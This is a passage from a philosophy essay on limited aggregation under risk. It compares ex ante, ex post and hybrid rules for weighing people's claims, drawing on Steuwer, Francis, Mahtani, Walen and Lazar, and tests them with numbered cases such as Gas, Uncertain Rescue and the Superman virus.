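Two further ways of stopping the comet bring out the difficulty. In Guns, a separate randomised gun points at each Californian and has a one-in-forty-million chance of killing that person. In Gas, a case that Steuwer adds, there is a one-in-forty-million chance that a gas turns toxic and kills everyone in California. Each Californian's risk is the same as in Wheel, and all three cases have one expected death. The worst-hit rule nevertheless treats them differently when Bob's leg is at stake on the other side:

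| Case | Chance that anyone dies | Claim of the worst-hit Californian | Sum of relevant Californian claims | Whom the rule protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | The Californians |
| Guns | 63% | 632,000 | About 999,900 | The Californians |
| Gas | 1 in 40,000,000 | 0.025 | 0 | Bob |

In Guns, there is a 63% chance of at least one death, a 26% chance of at least two and an 8% chance of at least three. The first three places in the ranking therefore have claims of about 632,000, 264,000 and 80,000 units. A claim must be at least 500 units to count against Bob's, and the claims of the first six places all meet that threshold.

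In Gas, everyone dies or no one does. The worst-hit person and the forty-millionth both have a one-in-forty-million chance of death, so all the claims weigh 0.025 units and none counts against Bob's. Adding more people doesn't change this, since it lengthens the ranking without strengthening any claim. If the same gas threatened eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 200, but the rule would still favour Bob. If a broken finger weighs 500 units, the rule would even favour preventing one broken finger over protecting the eight billion, because a competing claim would need 5 units to count.

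When risks are perfectly correlated, the worst-hit rule gives each person the same claim as the ex ante view does. This is why the two views disagree about Ted but would both save the Texans. The New Yorkers who might die in the disaster have claims of 100 units each, whether we describe them by name or by their place in a ranking. Human extinction would also strike everyone together, so the worst-hit rule can take no more account of the number of people who would die in it than the ex ante view can.

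Steuwer presents the difficulty as a conflict between two principles that ex post theorists have reason to accept. The first is that we should discount the claim of the worst-hit person, the second-worst-hit and so on by the chance that they escape harm, which makes the claims in Gas trivial. The second, which he calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, is that we should treat cases alike if they differ only in how the same expected loss is spread over possible outcomes. This principle makes Gas as hard to justify as Wheel.

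We could reject equal treatment. Victor Tadros argues that we have a special reason to avoid situations where harm is certain. He would rather accept a 50% chance of one death and a 25% chance of two than one certain death, though the expected number of deaths is the same. Steuwer answers that a death is just as bad for the person who dies however many others die. I see no good reason in Tadros's example to think otherwise.

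Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, rejects equal treatment for a different reason. Suppose we must either fire a revolver once at a person, with one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The expected loss is equal, but Zameska thinks a contractualist must destroy the box. Contractualists owe justification to actual people, and if the box is empty, there is nobody inside whose interests could justify firing at the person outside. Even if this argument is sound, it doesn't support the verdict in Gas, because all forty million Californians certainly exist and only their fate is uncertain.

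Another response is to keep equal treatment and multiply the worst-hit person's claim by the number of people who would suffer equally. In Gas this gives 40,000,000 × 0.025 = 1,000,000 units, enough to outweigh Bob's leg. But in a case of Scanlon's, a worker named Jones is suffering agonising electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for millions of viewers. Multiplying one viewer's annoyance by the size of the audience would justify leaving Jones in pain if the audience were large enough, a conclusion that limited aggregation is supposed to rule out.

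### Comparing claims within each state

The third version, a state-by-state rule, takes account of everyone who would die in the worst case. Its basic form is a simplified version of a principle that Lazar considers but does not finally adopt:

1. List the possible states and their probabilities.
2. For each state, work out what claims people would have if it were the actual one.
3. Drop any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing claim in the same state.
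4. Multiply each remaining claim by the probability of its state.
5. Add up the results across all states, and choose the option with the larger total.

This rule discounts the New Yorkers' claims only after testing them for relevance, so it favors protecting New York by 800 million units to 100 million. In Gas, the Californians' claims total one million units under this rule, against Bob's 50,000.

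Steuwer's objection begins with a case he calls Uncertain Rescue. We can either rescue Anne, a trapped miner, or cure a very large number of sore throats. Anne showed signs of life seconds ago, but there is a small chance she will be dead when we reach her. Suppose the probability that she is alive is 0.999 and a sore throat weighs 1 unit.

If Anne is alive, her claim of 1,000,000 makes every sore throat irrelevant. If she is dead, she has no claim, so the sore throats count. Discounting each claim by the probability that it counts leaves Anne with 999,000 units and each sore throat with 0.001. Just over 999 million sore throats therefore outweigh an almost certain rescue, although no number of them would outweigh a rescue that was certain to succeed.

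Harms slightly larger than a sore throat cause the same problem with far fewer than a billion people. The loss of a finger weighs 5,000 units and is irrelevant to a death. If there is a 1% chance that Anne is already dead, each finger contributes 50 units in that state, and 19,801 fingers outweigh her remaining 990,000 units. Since real rescues always have some chance of failure, Steuwer concludes that limited aggregation would have almost no practical effect under this rule.

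The obvious fix is to test relevance across states as well as within them, so that a claim must be relevant to the strongest competing claim in any state. Steuwer finds some support for this in Kamm's idea that it is disrespectful to consider a sore throat when someone's life is at stake. Perhaps it is also disrespectful to count sore throats in the state where Anne is dead, since she may well be alive.

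This leads to the opposite mistake in Desperate Rescue. The team has heard nothing from Anne for a long time, and the same resources could relieve many people's moderate chronic pain. Suppose that a million people have this pain, that it weighs 5,000 units for each of them, and that Anne has a one-in-a-million chance of being alive. Her discounted claim is 1 unit, while relieving the pain is worth almost five billion. Yet if we test for relevance before discounting, the pain claims count for nothing, because each is below the 10,000 units needed to count against a death. Anne's claim therefore prevails, and it would still prevail if her chance of being alive were one in a trillion.

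We could discount every claim by the probability of its state before testing it, which would give the right answer about Anne in both cases. In Desperate Rescue, her claim of 1 unit is too weak to exclude the pain sufferers. In Uncertain Rescue, her claim of 999,000 units excludes the sore throats even in the state where she is dead.

Steuwer's third case, Anonymous Rescue, involves a sinking ship with 10,000 people on board. At most one of them is still alive, there is about a 50% chance that nobody is, and we have no idea who the survivor might be. There are therefore 10,001 possible states, one for each possible survivor and one in which everyone is dead. Each person has a 1/20,000 chance of being the survivor, and therefore has a discounted claim of 50 units.

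Suppose we could use the rescue boat to save other people's fingers instead. In the state where everyone on the ship is dead, each finger has a discounted claim of 2,500 units, which the ship's 50-unit claims cannot exclude. The ship's claims total 500,000 units, so 201 fingers outweigh them. But if the possible survivor were one known person with the same 50% chance of being alive, her claim would be 500,000 units on its own. A finger would then need a claim of 5,000 units to count, so no number of fingers could outweigh her claim. This approach therefore has the bias towards identified victims that ex post views were meant to avoid.

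An ex post theorist might say that we have counted the states wrongly. If it doesn't matter morally who the survivor is, the 10,000 states with a survivor are one state, with a probability of 50%, in which someone needs rescuing. Steuwer points out that this assumes what ex post theorists usually try to prove. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, for instance, treat "Adam does badly" and "Bill does badly" as two states and argue that Teresa should make the same choice in both. If the two were a single state, her decision would involve no uncertainty.

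Merging states also fails if the people on board face different harms. Steuwer imagines that each would suffer a different harm, ranging from the loss of a limb to death. These states differ in a way that matters morally, so we cannot treat them as one. Describing them all as a 50% chance of saving someone from at least the loss of a limb would ignore how much worse most of the harms are.

A better description would use the average harm that the possible survivor faces. But the worst-hit rule already measures claims by the average loss of whoever needs rescuing, discounted by the chance that nobody does. The change would therefore bring back the problem with Gas.

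Steuwer thinks that these failures strengthen the case for the ex ante view. Uncertain Rescue and Desperate Rescue do support the ex ante view, since it handles both without difficulty. Anonymous Rescue does not, because on the ex ante view each person on the ship also has a claim of 50 units, while a claim to save a finger has its full 5,000, so 101 fingers are enough to outweigh the rescue. The case counts against the state-by-state rule only because that rule was supposed to do better than the ex ante view.

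### How many others share the risk

Francis objects more generally that ex post views fail to respect the separateness of persons. Francis compares three lotteries, each with 100 million numbered tickets, in which the holder of the winning number dies. In each case we can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger.

- In Fair Lottery, 99 million people hold one ticket each.
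- In Unfair Lottery, Ted holds 99 million tickets and nobody else has any.
- In Single-Person Fair Lottery, Bill holds one ticket and nobody else has any.

There is a 99% chance that someone dies in both Fair Lottery and Unfair Lottery, so ex post views treat these cases alike. Since a broken finger is irrelevant to Ted's nearly certain death, on these views we should stop the lottery in both cases, and the broken fingers must be irrelevant in Fair Lottery too. In Single-Person Fair Lottery, however, the broken fingers must be relevant, because it is clearly permissible to prevent them when Bill's risk is smaller than many that we impose on people by driving.

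Bill's own risk is one in 100 million whether he enters alone or with others, but on the worst-hit rule, the claim of the worst-hit person grows by 0.01 units with each new ticket holder. If a broken finger weighs 500 units, it stops being relevant once that claim exceeds 50,000 units. All 99 million broken fingers therefore count when there are five million ticket holders, but none of them counts if one more person holds a ticket.

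Francis thinks this violates the Individualist Restriction on Claims, a condition that anyone who appeals to the separateness of persons should accept. It holds that the strength and relevance of a person's claim cannot depend on how many equally strong claims it competes with, as long as there is at least one, or on whether we can satisfy it together with other claims. If the broken fingers are relevant to Bill's small risk, they must remain relevant when 99 million people each run the same risk.

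The state-by-state rule satisfies this condition, since it compares individual claims within each state. But there is a 1% chance that nobody holds the winning number, and in that state no claim competes with the broken fingers. They contribute 99,000,000 × 500 × 0.01 = 495 million units, far more than the 990,000 on the other side. Under the rule, we would therefore prevent the broken fingers even in Unfair Lottery, and leave Ted with a 99% risk of death.

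Otsuka's point about flesh-and-blood victims suggests another reply. Someone will almost certainly die in Fair Lottery, so perhaps that person has a strong claim, even though we cannot say who it is. Francis calls this an anonymous claim and asks who has it. Suppose Bill's number will come up. If he has a strong claim for that reason, he must also have one when he enters alone with the same ticket. But then we would need to know the winning number to tell whether we may prevent the broken fingers. If he has a strong claim only when others enter too, its strength depends on those other people, which the Individualist Restriction forbids.

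A defender could answer that the lottery is indeterministic, so there is no fact yet about whose number will come up. Someone may then have the strong claim even though it is not true of any particular person that they have it. Francis accepts that this is consistent with the idea that only individuals have claims, but denies that it solves the problem. Bill definitely lacks a strong claim when he enters alone, since otherwise it would be unclear whether we may drive someone to hospital. The same is true of every other ticket holder. By the Individualist Restriction, each of them also definitely lacks a strong claim when they all enter together, so nobody could have it.

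Both of Francis's answers depend on the Individualist Restriction, which an ex post theorist can reject. Francis concedes that this would be consistent, but asks how such a theorist could then explain why many headaches do not outweigh a life. Otsuka's contrast between small risks and headaches at least partly explains this, since the 99 million small risks in Fair Lottery will almost certainly lead to one person's death. On this account, the other ticket holders make it more likely that someone will suffer a loss as great as Bill's would be, without making Bill's loss any worse. That is a reason to count the likely victim's claim in full, but it does not explain why the worst-hit rule should give so little weight to a small chance that forty million people die together.

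## Choosing which probability counts and how people are described

Applying an ex ante view requires a figure for each person's chance of death, and the same facts can support more than one. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a woman dies. Before the toss, her chance of death is one half. After the coin has landed under somebody's hand, whether she dies is no longer a matter of chance. People who can't see the coin will still put her chance of death at one half, but only because they don't know how it landed.

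Objective risk, or chance, is a feature of the world, like the even odds of a coin that nobody has tossed. Epistemic risk, or credence, is how likely an outcome is given what an agent knows. Frick discounts a person's claim by epistemic risk. Steuwer defends a rival view, objective ex ante contractualism, which discounts claims by objective risk.

### A fixed victim and a lottery still to be drawn

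The two views disagree about the comet case in which a dust cloud will kill the one Californian with a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" refers to the same person whatever we do, and the cloud would certainly kill that person. So Steuwer gives this Californian a claim of 1,000,000 units, which outweighs the 50,000 units of Bob's leg. On Frick's view, each Californian has a claim of 0.025 units, so we should save the leg.

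When a roulette wheel will pick the victim, no particular person is the victim yet. "The Californian whom the ball will hit" could turn out to be any of forty million people, each with an objective risk of one in forty million. Steuwer would then save Bob's leg, as he would in Guns and Gas, where each person's objective risk is the same.

Steuwer's argument concerns what it takes to justify an act to someone. He imagines the US president addressing the victim in advance, either as Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara or as the Californian with the genetic predisposition, whoever that is. Steuwer thinks these justifications are equally good, because a name and address add nothing of moral importance. Contractualists ask whether an act is justifiable, not whether anyone has justified it, and they already count complaints that nobody will voice.

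But if the president addresses the Californian whom the ball will hit, nobody yet fits that description. Bob could fairly ask for whose sake he must lose his leg. If we sacrifice his leg, the wheel will never spin, so nothing will ever settle who would have been hit.

This view removes one of the problems Rüger raised. When a computer fault destroys the list of 1,000 children whom the genotype vaccine will fail, their objective risk remains 100%, so they keep their strong claims to the lottery vaccine.

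Steuwer also uses objective risk to limit Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument from full information. A guardian who knew everything about a child's genes might refuse a vaccine that looked like a good bet to everyone else. But if the side effect occurs at random, the vaccine would still be a good bet even to someone who knew everything about the child.

Another of his cases counts against the worst-hit rule. Every Californian will lose a little finger to a pollutant unless the authorities release a chemical that gives each of them an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death. If the state decides for everyone, the worst-hit person's claim is about 632,000 units, as in Guns, and excludes the fingers. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, that claim is only about 11,000 units and the fingers count. So the rule forbids the state to release the chemical but permits each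 county to do so, although every resident faces the same choice between losing a finger and a tiny risk of death.

### Doomed and luckless victims

Steuwer argues that it matters whether anything determined in advance who would die, even though the victim dies either way, because being doomed differs from being luckless. He draws on the philosopher John Broome's remark that people who miss out on a scarce good have more to complain about if they never had a chance of getting it.

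His main example is a wartime story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. Pilots at an Allied air base in the South Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half would have carried extra bombs instead of fuel for the return flight and would certainly have died, while the other half would have stayed behind. The base rejected the plan, although it would have cut the death rate from 75% to 50%.

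Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as objectionable if all the pilots took off without knowing whose planes carried the bombs. Each would then have an epistemic risk of 50%, so Frick's view might support the plan. On Steuwer's view, some pilots are certain to die once they take off, so the order to fly is wrong. A fair draw that gave everyone an equal chance beforehand doesn't justify the order, because each separate act must be justifiable when we perform it.

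Supporters of limited aggregation cannot get this result from objective risk alone. Suppose there are 100 pilots. The plan takes a 25% chance of survival from each of the 50 doomed pilots, so each has a claim of 250,000 units against it. It spares each of the other 50 a 75% risk of death, so each has a claim of 750,000 units in its favour. All these claims are relevant, and they total 37.5 million units for the plan and 12.5 million against it, so limited aggregation favours the plan. To reject it, a supporter of limited aggregation would have to count being doomed as a further harm of more than 500,000 units to each doomed pilot.

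### Acting without knowing what is settled

The distinction can also reverse a decision even when nothing the rescuer can observe has changed. Suppose the lottery that will kill 800 New Yorkers took place yesterday and the names are in a sealed envelope. Each of the 800 has a claim of 1,000,000 units, so we should save them instead of Ted. If the draw takes place tomorrow, each New Yorker has a claim of 100 units, so we should save Ted.

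Steuwer softens this result by allowing that enough statistical deaths can override an individual's claim. Many philosophers similarly think that preventing a catastrophe can justify violating a right. Like Frick's appeal to well-being, Steuwer's reply needs an account of why deaths can override a claim but headaches cannot.

A regulator may not know which kind of risk a policy involves. A vaccine might kill one person in a million through a random mutation or through an inherited trait, and Steuwer accepts that the mechanism matters morally. He says we often have some idea which mechanism is more likely, but he doesn't explain how to act when we are unsure which it is.

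Suppose scientists think there is a 10% chance that the dust cloud kills through a gene and a 90% chance that it kills at random. If we multiply the predisposed Californian's claim by 10%, it weighs 100,000 units and still outweighs Bob's leg. But this discounts a claim by credence, and on this view, we shouldn't do that when a victim is already fixed. If we don't discount the claim, Bob must lose his leg on even the faintest suspicion of a genetic cause.

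The view is even harder to apply when we don't know whether there is a victim at all. Anne, the miner from whom rescuers have heard nothing for a long time, is already either alive or dead, so her objective chance of being alive is one or zero. Since no description of her will reveal which, the rescuers have to rely on credence. The same is true of the threat to New York if its cause is already in place, and perhaps of the danger from AI.

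Determinism raises a more general worry. If the laws of physics fix every event in advance, the roulette ball's victim is as doomed as the person with the gene. Steuwer replies that chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. People can choose to toss a coin, but they can't choose to toss it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. At the level of human choices, both outcomes of the toss really are possible, and he thinks the same is true of road accidents.

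This reply preserves the distinction but leaves its boundary unclear. Genes are microscopic too, so Steuwer needs a reason to count them among the settled facts but exclude the tiny physical differences that determine where a ball will land.

### One patient with two names

Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, first argued that a person's prospects may depend on how we pick that person out, even when everyone agrees to use credence. Mahtani (2020), in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, describes a doctor, Penelope, who is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda. The receptionist tells her that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows that these are the same two women, but thinks Ms Smith is equally likely to be Alice or Belinda.

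Penelope has one dose of medicine. A patient will have a well-being of 10 with the full dose, 4 with half and 0 with none. Penelope can give the whole dose to the first arrival or split it, and the women's expected well-being is as follows:

| Patient | Whole dose to the first arrival | Split dose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 |
| Belinda | 5 | 4 |
| Ms Smith | 10 | 4 |
| Ms Jones | 0 | 4 |

If Penelope thinks of her patients as Alice and Belinda, giving away the whole dose offers both of them a better prospect than splitting it, so the ex ante Pareto principle rules out splitting. If she thinks of them as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, one gains and the other loses, so the principle doesn't rank the two options.

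The total is 10 for the whole dose and 8 for the split dose under either pair of names, so under full aggregation Penelope should choose the same option whichever pair she uses. Under limited aggregation, what she should choose may depend on the names, because a new description can change the size of individual claims, and a claim's size determines whether it is relevant. Mahtani notes that this problem affects theories of competing claims whenever they use ex ante claims.

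Insisting on proper names doesn't solve the problem. If a coin has landed out of sight under a sofa, we can use the name "Frank" for Chris if it landed heads and for Dom if it landed tails. Frank is a real person, and if we knew enough about him, we might find it natural to care about his prospects. Almost any decision that involves uncertainty and more than one person allows rival descriptions of this kind.

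Mahtani proposes that one option is better in prospect for everyone only if it is better under every set of descriptions that covers each person exactly once. If one such set were enough, the principle would nearly always favour the larger total, as utilitarianism does, because we can nearly always find descriptions that spread the total evenly over everyone.

Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that this solution rules out too much. Suppose half a dose does almost nothing and Penelope would rather toss a coin for the whole dose. Both patients want her to. But if we call the loser "Ms Unlucky", the toss is worse for Ms Unlucky than a split dose, so it is not better under every description. One could reply, using Steuwer's distinction, that before the toss "Ms Unlucky" does not yet refer to a particular person whose prospects we could consider.

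Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk argue in *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025) that a better solution is available, and that the damage to ethics would be limited even without one. For limited aggregation, the damage could still be serious if the right description remained in doubt. In *Names that contain multitudes*, Mahtani advises policymakers to ask whether describing people differently would change their decision, as it sometimes would.

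### Is Superman one person at risk or two?

Francis imagines that a villain's virus has infected everyone in a large city. Superman will die of it, and the others will each suffer a harm slightly too small to be relevant to certain death. We can cure either Superman or everyone else. We know that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne, who both live in the city, and we consider the two possibilities equally likely.

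Suppose each of the other patients would lose 9,000 units. If we consider Clark and Bruce by name, each has a claim of about 500,000 units. A competing claim is then relevant if it is at least about 5,000 units, so the other patients' claims are relevant, and 112 of them are enough to outweigh the two men's. But if we consider Superman under that name, he has a claim of 1,000,000 units. The threshold is then 10,000 units, so the other patients' claims are not relevant, and we should cure Superman however many other patients there are.

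We could settle the matter by describing people by their place in a ranking, as the worst-hit rule does. "The person who would lose most" is certain to die, so we should cure Superman. Francis attributes this approach to Steuwer, but Steuwer constructs the ranking on behalf of ex post theorists and rejects it himself. Steuwer's own view also favours Superman, because Superman's identity is already settled.

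Francis proposes instead that exactly one description must pick out each person who believes they face a risk, and that the claim we attach to it must match that person's own assessment of their risk. Two sets of descriptions that meet this condition can't give the same person different claims, since both must match the same assessment. The proposal fits Voorhoeve's method of imagining oneself in each person's position in turn.

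However, Francis applies the condition only when the agent and everyone affected have the same information. Superman knows who he is and we don't, so Francis leaves his case open. The table shows the strongest claim against death in three cases:

| Case | Ranking by loss | Francis's condition | Objective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust cloud: a gene has fixed the victim, but nobody knows who it is | 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 1,000,000 |
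| Roulette wheel: nothing has fixed the victim yet | 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Superman: the victim knows, but the rescuer doesn't | 1,000,000 | No answer | 1,000,000 |

A natural extension of Francis's condition would use whatever each person knows about their own risk. Superman would then have a claim of 1,000,000 units. The claim of the Californian with the gene would rise from 0.025 to 1,000,000 units when she opened a letter with her test results, even if she told nobody. A defender of the extension would have to explain why reading a letter should make it so much more important to save her.

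### Different models for different cases

Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues that different cases can call for different models of risk. Sometimes everyone's claims align when the agent has to act, because anyone who might later have a conflicting claim has a duty to waive it for the sake of others. Walen would use the ex ante model in these cases, and the ex post model where there is a known conflict and no such duty.

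One of Steuwer's examples seems to fit the ex ante model. A disease will make all forty million Californians limp for two months. A vaccine would prevent this but carries a one-in-four-million risk of death, so about ten people would die if everyone received it. If the limp weighs 400 units, each person gains 400 units from the vaccine and has an expected loss of 0.25. The worst-hit rule would forbid the vaccine, since a limp is irrelevant to an almost certain death. Walen's approach permits it if the few who die had a duty to waive their complaints.

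Steuwer doubts that shared interests explain why the vaccine is permissible. He thinks we could still use it if it did nothing for a small group whom nobody could identify, even though its members would still bear the risk. Walen could reply that these people have a duty to accept so small a risk for other people's health. But then forty million Californians may have the same duty to stand under a roulette wheel whose ten balls would kill ten of them, in order to save Bob's leg. Each would again face a one-in-four-million risk.

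Walen also argues that officials need no separate social view of certain risks if they are merely confirming that individuals may take them. But when officials regulate problems that emerge from many people's choices, he thinks they are performing an act of their own and should judge it by whichever model fits.

The choice between Ted and the 800 New Yorkers looks like a known conflict, since saving Ted benefits none of them. If the 800 have no duty to waive their claims, then on the ex post model each claim counts in full and we should save them. But on Steuwer's account of duties, no New Yorker can complain if we save Ted, because before the draw each faces a risk so small that she would have to accept it to save him. If that amounts to a duty to waive her claim, Walen's proposal implies that we should save Ted. To avoid this, Walen has to explain why a duty to accept a small risk doesn't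 oblige the people who turn out to be its victims to give up their claims.

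## Rules that combine a person's own risk with the harm that may follow

Walen would choose between the ex ante and ex post models case by case, but other philosophers use both measures in a single decision. They hope to count the 800 deaths that the ex ante view leaves out when it favours Ted, while avoiding the problems that ex post rules have with correlated risks and uncertain rescues. Lazar and Francis have each worked out such a rule in detail, and they assign different roles to the two measures.

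### Four requirements

Lazar begins with four requirements, which he draws from the objections of people who think limited aggregation cannot cope with risk:

1. If the harms at risk are relevant to each other, many low risks can together outweigh a high one. A large enough group with a one-in-ten-million risk of death should come before one person with a 1/2 risk.
2. No number of minor harms can outweigh a high individual risk of a grave harm. Otherwise limited aggregation would apply only when outcomes are certain, which in practice they never are.
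3. Minor harms can outweigh a low individual risk of a grave harm. We may drive to the shop for popcorn even though we might kill someone on the way.
4. It can be permissible to begin a long series of such low risks, although someone will very probably suffer the grave harm in the end. If we plant trees along highways because they look nice, one of them will eventually contribute to a fatal crash.

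The ex ante view fails the first requirement. It protects the person with the 1/2 risk however large the group is.

The second requirement protects a particular person who is in serious danger. Some supporters of limited aggregation want a stronger version that ignores minor harms whenever someone or other is likely to suffer the grave one. Lazar leaves this version out because it conflicts with the fourth requirement, since a long series of low risks also makes it likely that someone will die for the sake of small benefits.

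### Claims and duties of rescue

Before adding risk, Lazar restates limited aggregation as a principle he calls Maximise Satisfaction of Claims. Everyone who stands to lose something has an interest, but only some interests are claims, and the rest have no weight against a claim. If we leave a claim unsatisfied, we wrong its holder to some degree, even if we were right to do so overall.

Lazar tells the two apart with an extended form of Voorhoeve's test. We ask whether a person would have a duty to give up saving herself for the sake of the people on the other side. If she would, their interests "sufficiently outweigh" hers. For two options, the principle works like this:

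1. Measure each person's interest by the difference between how well she fares under one option and under the other.
2. Compare it with each competing interest in turn, and ignore any that it sufficiently outweighs.
3. Add up the competing interests that remain. Unless their total sufficiently outweighs the person's own interest, she has a claim, and it is as strong as her interest.
4. Choose the option that satisfies the larger sum of claims. If the claims tie or nobody has one, choose the option that produces more well-being.

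Suppose one side sufficiently outweighs the other if it is more than 100 times as large on the unit scale. A dying person then has a claim against any number of people with headaches, who have no claim themselves. If the alternative is to save other people's legs, and losing both legs counts as 100,000 units, everyone has a claim as long as no more than 1,000 people would lose their legs. Above that number, the dying person loses his claim.

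The third step departs from Voorhoeve, who compares claims only one to one. Lazar thinks duties of rescue do not depend only on such comparisons. You might have a duty to give up both your legs if this would save each of a great many people from losing one leg, although none of them would lose as much as you. He argues that if the number of people who would benefit can create a duty to give way, it can also remove a claim.

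This change has an awkward result in cases with several deaths. It takes 101 pairs of legs to outweigh ten deaths, but 1,001 to outweigh eleven. When eleven people are dying, each person who stands to lose her legs faces 11 million units, 110 times her own interest, so she has no claim. The eleven keep their claims until the legs together weigh more than 100 million units, the weight of 1,000 pairs. Voorhoeve's one-to-one comparison would require only 111 pairs. A different cut-off would only move the jump, and all three of the rules for risk that Lazar builds on this principle have the same problem.

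The fallback in the fourth step helps with cyclic rankings. Lazar imagines three people who have poisoned one another in a circle. Alf owes Billie the only antidote, Billie owes it to Celeste, and Celeste owes it to Alf. If they followed only these duties, they would keep passing the antidote round until they all died. They should instead treat the duties as tied and draw lots. Similarly, if ranking three options by claims produces a circle, we should treat the claims as tied and compare well-being.

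### Lazar's ex post principle

An ordinary expected-value calculation based on this principle would fail the second requirement, so Lazar builds probability into the definition of a claim. His ex post principle is the fuller form of the state-by-state rule:

1. For each possible outcome of an option, work out what each person loses in it, compared with what that person could have expected from the other option in the same circumstances.
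2. Test relevance with the full harms that people would suffer, without discounting them.
3. To decide whether someone has a claim, compare her loss with the total of the relevant losses on the other side, each discounted by its probability.
4. Discount each claim by the probability of the outcome it belongs to, add up the claims on each side and choose the option that satisfies the larger total.

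The comparison in the first step can reduce a loss. If Xavier dies in one outcome, but the other option would have left him with a 1/4 risk of death, his loss in that outcome is 750,000 units rather than 1,000,000.

The principle meets the first three requirements, at least as Lazar applies it. Suppose we can spare Xavier a 1/100,000 risk of death or 2,000 other people a headache each. Xavier has a claim in the outcome where he dies, but it weighs only 10 units after discounting. Each headache sufferer also has a claim, since 10 units do not sufficiently outweigh 1, so we should treat the headaches.

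Suppose we must decide in advance whether to make this choice 100,000 times, with different people each time. The 100,000 people at risk face one expected death between them, or 1,000,000 units, so the headache sufferers no longer have claims. The people at risk keep theirs, because a headache is irrelevant to a death. We would have to prevent the risks, even though running each one would be permissible if we decided on it separately. So the principle fails the fourth requirement.

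### The first hybrid

Lazar again looks to duties of rescue for a better rule. He imagines two planned terrorist attacks with the same expected number of deaths, one in a subway station and one in an airport lounge. More people pass through the station, so each person there runs a lower risk. The risk you would have a duty to accept to prevent either attack seems to depend on the expected deaths, and hardly at all on how many people share the risk. Yet you would have no duty to accept a 9/10 risk of death to spare any number of people a headache. On this view, we weigh the risk to the rescuer against the harms that other people would actually suffer.

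The first hybrid turns this into a rule:

1. Work out each person's ex ante interest, which is the difference between her expected well-being under the two options.
2. List the harms that people on the other side might suffer, at full size, and ignore those that her ex ante interest sufficiently outweighs.
3. Discount each remaining harm by its probability and add them up.
4. Unless this total sufficiently outweighs her ex ante interest, she has a claim as strong as that interest.
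5. Choose the option that satisfies the larger sum of claims. If the claims do not settle the matter, choose the option with the greater expected well-being.

Suppose we can spare Xavier a 1/2 risk of death or spare each of ten million people a 1/1,000,000 risk of death. The figures on the unit scale are as follows:

| | Xavier | Each of the ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante interest | 500,000 | 1 |
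| Relevant expected harm on the other side | 10,000,000 | 500,000 |
| How many times larger the other side is | 20 | 500,000 |
| Has a claim? | Yes | No |

Lazar's own judgment is the same. Nobody has a duty to accept a 1/2 risk of death to prevent ten expected deaths, but anyone would have to accept a one-in-a-million risk to spare a stranger a 1/2 risk. So only Xavier, who faces the 1/2 risk, has a claim. On the first hybrid we save him, which prevents half an expected death instead of ten.

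Xavier would lose his claim once the number of expected deaths became large enough. Lazar does not know whether this happens at 10, 100 or 1,000. With the cut-off used here, it happens above 50 expected deaths, when more than 50 million people share the risk. The first hybrid therefore avoids the worst result of the ex ante view, which would favour Xavier however many people shared the risk. It still fails the first requirement as Lazar states it, because many low risks of death ought to outweigh one high risk well before that point.

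### The second hybrid

The second hybrid adds a step between the fourth and fifth. We add up all the claims that one option would satisfy and compare the sum with the relevant expected harms on the other side. If those harms are greater, even slightly, they defeat the claims. In the fifth step we count only undefeated claims.

Ten million units of relevant expected harm now defeat Xavier's claim of 500,000 units. No claims remain, so we compare expected well-being and avert the ten expected deaths.

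The added step does not weaken the protection against minor harms. If Xavier has a 9/10 risk of death and each person on the other side would have a headache, his interest of 900,000 units makes the headaches irrelevant, so we save him however many headaches there are.

The rule also meets the fourth requirement. In the example with 2,000 headaches, Xavier's interest is 10 units. The headaches are relevant to it and their total is 200 times as large, so he has no claim. If we make the choice 100,000 times, the people at risk still have no claims, and the headache sufferers lose theirs because one expected death is now at stake. We then compare 200 million headaches with one expected death and treat the headaches, as we would in each single choice.

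Lazar does not discuss the Texans and the New Yorkers, but the second hybrid implies that we should protect New York. Each New Yorker might lose 1,000,000 units, which is relevant to a Texan's certain death. After discounting, the New Yorkers' possible losses total 800 million units. That is 800 times what any one Texan stands to lose, so no Texan has a claim. No New Yorker has one either, so we protect New York because it has more expected deaths. If nobody ever has a duty to give up their life for others, the Texans keep claims worth 100 million units, but the New Yorkers' 800 million units of relevant harm defeat them. The rule discounts each possible death separately before adding them up, so it makes no difference that the New Yorkers would all die together.

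Someone who thinks concentrating a danger on one person is worse than spreading it may prefer the first hybrid. Lazar would use that consideration only to break ties. He allows that others could give it extra weight within the second hybrid if they can justify that weight.

### Why only a person's own risk gives a claim

In the second hybrid, possible deaths can defeat a claim but do not themselves give anyone a claim. Lazar explains this by tying claims to respect. Whether you treat someone with respect depends partly on what you know, or should know, about how your act will affect them. If you expose a person to a tiny risk for good reason and she is harmed, on this account she has no remaining complaint against you.

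Duties of rescue depend on knowledge in a similar way. A phone call to the right person in Brazil could probably prevent a murder today with almost no burden on the caller. But someone who does not know whom to call does not breach a duty by not calling.

This explains well who may complain afterwards, but not why interests that give their holders no complaint should be able to defeat the claim of someone who has one. Lazar admits that this part of the view needs more argument. He gives possible harms equal weight because he sees ex ante and ex post interests as only two ways of combining probability with well-being, which we should weigh alike unless we have a reason not to.

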